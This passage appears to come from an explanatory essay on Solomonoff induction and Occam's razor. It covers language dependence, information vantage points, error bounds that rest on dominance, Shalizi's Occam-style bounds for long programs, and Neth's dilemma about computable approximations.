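Learning theory recommends choosing from a small family of functions, but this doesn't favour the identity over the cubic, because each belongs to a small family. The identity is one of 361 linear functions, and the cubic is one of the 361 functions made by adding one of those to x³ − 4x². The second family looks contrived because its leading terms came from the data, yet if the cubic were the true function, this family would be the better one to use. Past experience doesn't settle the choice either, because a record of past problems is itself a dataset, and without a prior preference every continuation of it is equally credible.

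Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility, which they measure by the length of the shortest pointer that identifies an object, given all the information already available. They call that available information an information vantage point. For example, one can specify *Hamlet* by sending the full text, a compressed file, a download command or, if the reader knows the play, just its title.

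In the formal version, a string q holds all the background information, and M^q is the Solomonoff prior for programs that can consult q. For any data x and any predictor with code p, which gives x the probability μ_p(x),

log(1/M^q(x)) − log(1/μ_p(x)) ≤ log(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)) + constant.

The left-hand side is the number of extra bits that M^q needs to encode the data. The logarithm on the right is the number of bits that someone who already has q would save by also having access to p. A predictor can therefore beat M^q substantially only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. A predictor with Müller's string s built in beats M^q by about a million bits only because it contains a million bits about s. A further theorem shows that no short program can create such information.

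The vantage point can resolve the disagreement between languages U and V. If q holds both languages, each at a one-bit address, A and B both take 301 bits, so the 50 bits of evidence favour A. But this depends on the lengths of the addresses. If V's address were 60 bits shorter than U's, B would win by 10 bits. The constant in the theorem also depends on the underlying machine, although Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a machine that keeps it small.

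The verdict on the rigged polynomial basis depends on when the basis was available. Before the data arrive, no short pointer leads to the memorising curve. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about the cubic, which nobody could have singled out before all three observations were in. Once the data have arrived, the curve can be saved in a file, and the file's name is then a short pointer to it. A test for memorisation based on accessibility must therefore fix q before the training data arrive. Two people with different background information could still reach different verdicts, much as two reference models give different amounts of unintended memorisation.

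Musat, who calls language dependence the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, mentions this approach as a possible solution.

### The argument for believing shorter hypotheses

Even with an agreed language, one can ask why a shorter hypothesis should be more credible. The case for the Solomonoff prior combines several claims:

1. A learner should keep every hypothesis that fits the data.
2. Simpler hypotheses should start with higher probabilities.
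3. The length of the shortest program on a universal machine measures simplicity.
4. Each additional bit should halve the probability.
5. A learner with the resulting prior predicts every computable source with a bounded total error.

Keeping every hypothesis that fits is the least controversial of these claims, but it gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another.

Arithmetic gives some support to the preference for simple hypotheses. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.001 or more. Since there are infinitely many programs but only finitely many below any given length, nearly all long programs must have very low probabilities. But however an infinite list of hypotheses is ordered, nearly all the later ones must have very low probabilities, even if the list begins with a thousand programs of a million bits each.

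Ebtekar and colleagues offer a more factual reason. In an imagined population, each creature computes one function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and only creatures that return the input unchanged survive each test. If all functions are equally common at the start, only one in 19 survivors of three tests will pass a fourth on a new input. They argue that in nature, molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions with simple circuits arise more often and evolution can generalise.

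That argument depends on simple outputs being common in practice. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies patterns that are simple but rarely produced. For finite-state transducers, a limited kind of machine, it reports a prediction accuracy of only 63%. A simpler hypothesis is still often more likely, but the paper finds that the reverse is not rare, which somewhat weakens the case for Occam's razor in the physical world.

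Hutter et al. concede much of the objection to program length as a measure of simplicity. They note that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some code. They also cite a result by Leike and Hutter that Solomonoff's priors can take arbitrary values on sequences of any fixed length.

The weight need not halve with each extra bit of complexity either. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* says that any decreasing function of complexity would do, and gives 2^(−K) as an example. Feeding a machine fair coin tosses produces exactly this rate, but Sterkenburg points out that the coin need not be fair. If it lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a 40-digit program of all ones has a probability of about 1.5%, while a 10-digit program of all zeros has a probability of one in ten billion. The resulting predictions are still those of a Solomonoff prior on some other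 universal machine.

### What the error bound rewards

Of the five claims, only the error bound concerns how well the prior performs. Sterkenburg first argued in a 2016 article, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, that the proof of this bound does not rely on simplicity. The proof needs dominance, which means that every computable source has some positive weight w in the mixture. This limits the wasted bits to log(1/w), whatever the reason for choosing w.

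Suppose a prior gives the 112-bit parity rule a weight of 2^(−1000) and gives 2^(−112) to some rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the labels follow parity, the learner may waste up to 1,000 bits, instead of 112, before it predicts well. If they follow the longer rule, the limit on waste falls from 1,000 bits to 112. The theorem therefore gives a tighter bound when the prior puts more weight on the true source, but it does not show that true sources tend to be short. Both priors eventually lead to good predictions, so the preference for short programs matters only over a finite stretch of data, where the choice of language matters too.

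Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, raises a similar objection to a different family of results. According to these results, a rule that has a short description and classifies n examples correctly will probably have a low error rate on new ones. The proofs use shortness only to limit the number of candidates, since there are few short binary strings.

To show this, Shalizi numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For n = 1,000 there are 168 such rules. The chance that a rule with a 2% error rate classifies 1,000 independent examples without error is 0.98^1000, or about 1.7 × 10^(−9). The chance that any of the 168 rules with an error rate of 2% or more does so is therefore below 3 in 10 million. Most of the serial numbers are enormous, so the programs are presumably very long, but the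 guarantee is as good as for any other 168 rules fixed in advance.

A defender can answer that these rules do have short descriptions, since the formula and the value of m are enough to find each one. Ebtekar and colleagues argue more generally that if people can reach a long program by search or from existing knowledge, a short pointer to it exists. Shalizi also allows for a random set of rules, which no formula describes. If someone wrote the list down before seeing the data, eight bits are still enough to identify any of the 168 rules. This reply preserves the link between short descriptions and reliable predictions, but "short" now means easy to find on a list that existed before the data, which is close to Shalizi's own conclusion.

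Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to the truth, which is a different goal from predicting well. When data are scarce, a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one, because the correct one has too many quantities to estimate. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has constructed "anti-Occam" algorithms, which Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis consider ill-defined. Shalizi thinks they are well defined but depend on the chosen representation, as the original Occam algorithms do.

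### Neth's dilemma

The standard reply to the Solomonoff prior's language dependence is that different versions converge as data accumulate. The reply to its incomputability is that one can use a computable approximation. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two replies undermine each other.

The convergence result comes from dominance, meaning that any two Solomonoff priors give each other's predictions a positive weight. They therefore agree about which events have probability zero, and by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, they almost surely come to agree on the probability of every event as data accumulate. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement after any finite amount of data. On a natural machine, an endless run of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones, but on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, it has a longer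 one. After ten zeros, the two machines can lead to opposite predictions.

Computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior need not agree even eventually. Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to the computable sequence that contradicts all its predictions. Different approximations can give probability zero to different sequences. Suppose one learner assigns probability one half each to a fair coin and an endless run of zeros, while another assigns all its probability to the fair coin. If the data are all zeros, after 20 digits the first learner gives less than a one-in-a-million chance to a 1 coming next. The second gives a chance of one half, however long the run continues.

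Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart generalise this. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data. One could allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but Neth replies that this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid.

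The usual defence is that the exact prior can still serve as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard", an ideal to approach as computing power grows. Sterkenburg argues that this gives almost no guidance, because for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior. To say which approximations are better, one has to argue for a particular machine, and therefore for a particular bias.

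Ebtekar and colleagues defend a more modest claim than the original, that no predictor accessible from the same vantage point will do substantially better than M^q. They do not promise that M^q will predict accurately. Their argument gives a learner with unlimited computing power a reason to use M^q, but it does not show that shorter hypotheses are more likely to be true. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data to other work. For real systems, they suggest aiming for the same bound when the system has far more computing power than the predictors it competes with.

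In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, random networks were biased towards functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Sterkenburg would treat this as a particular bias matched to one kind of compression, rather than as an approximation to a universal prior, and would ask which kinds of data it does and doesn't suit.
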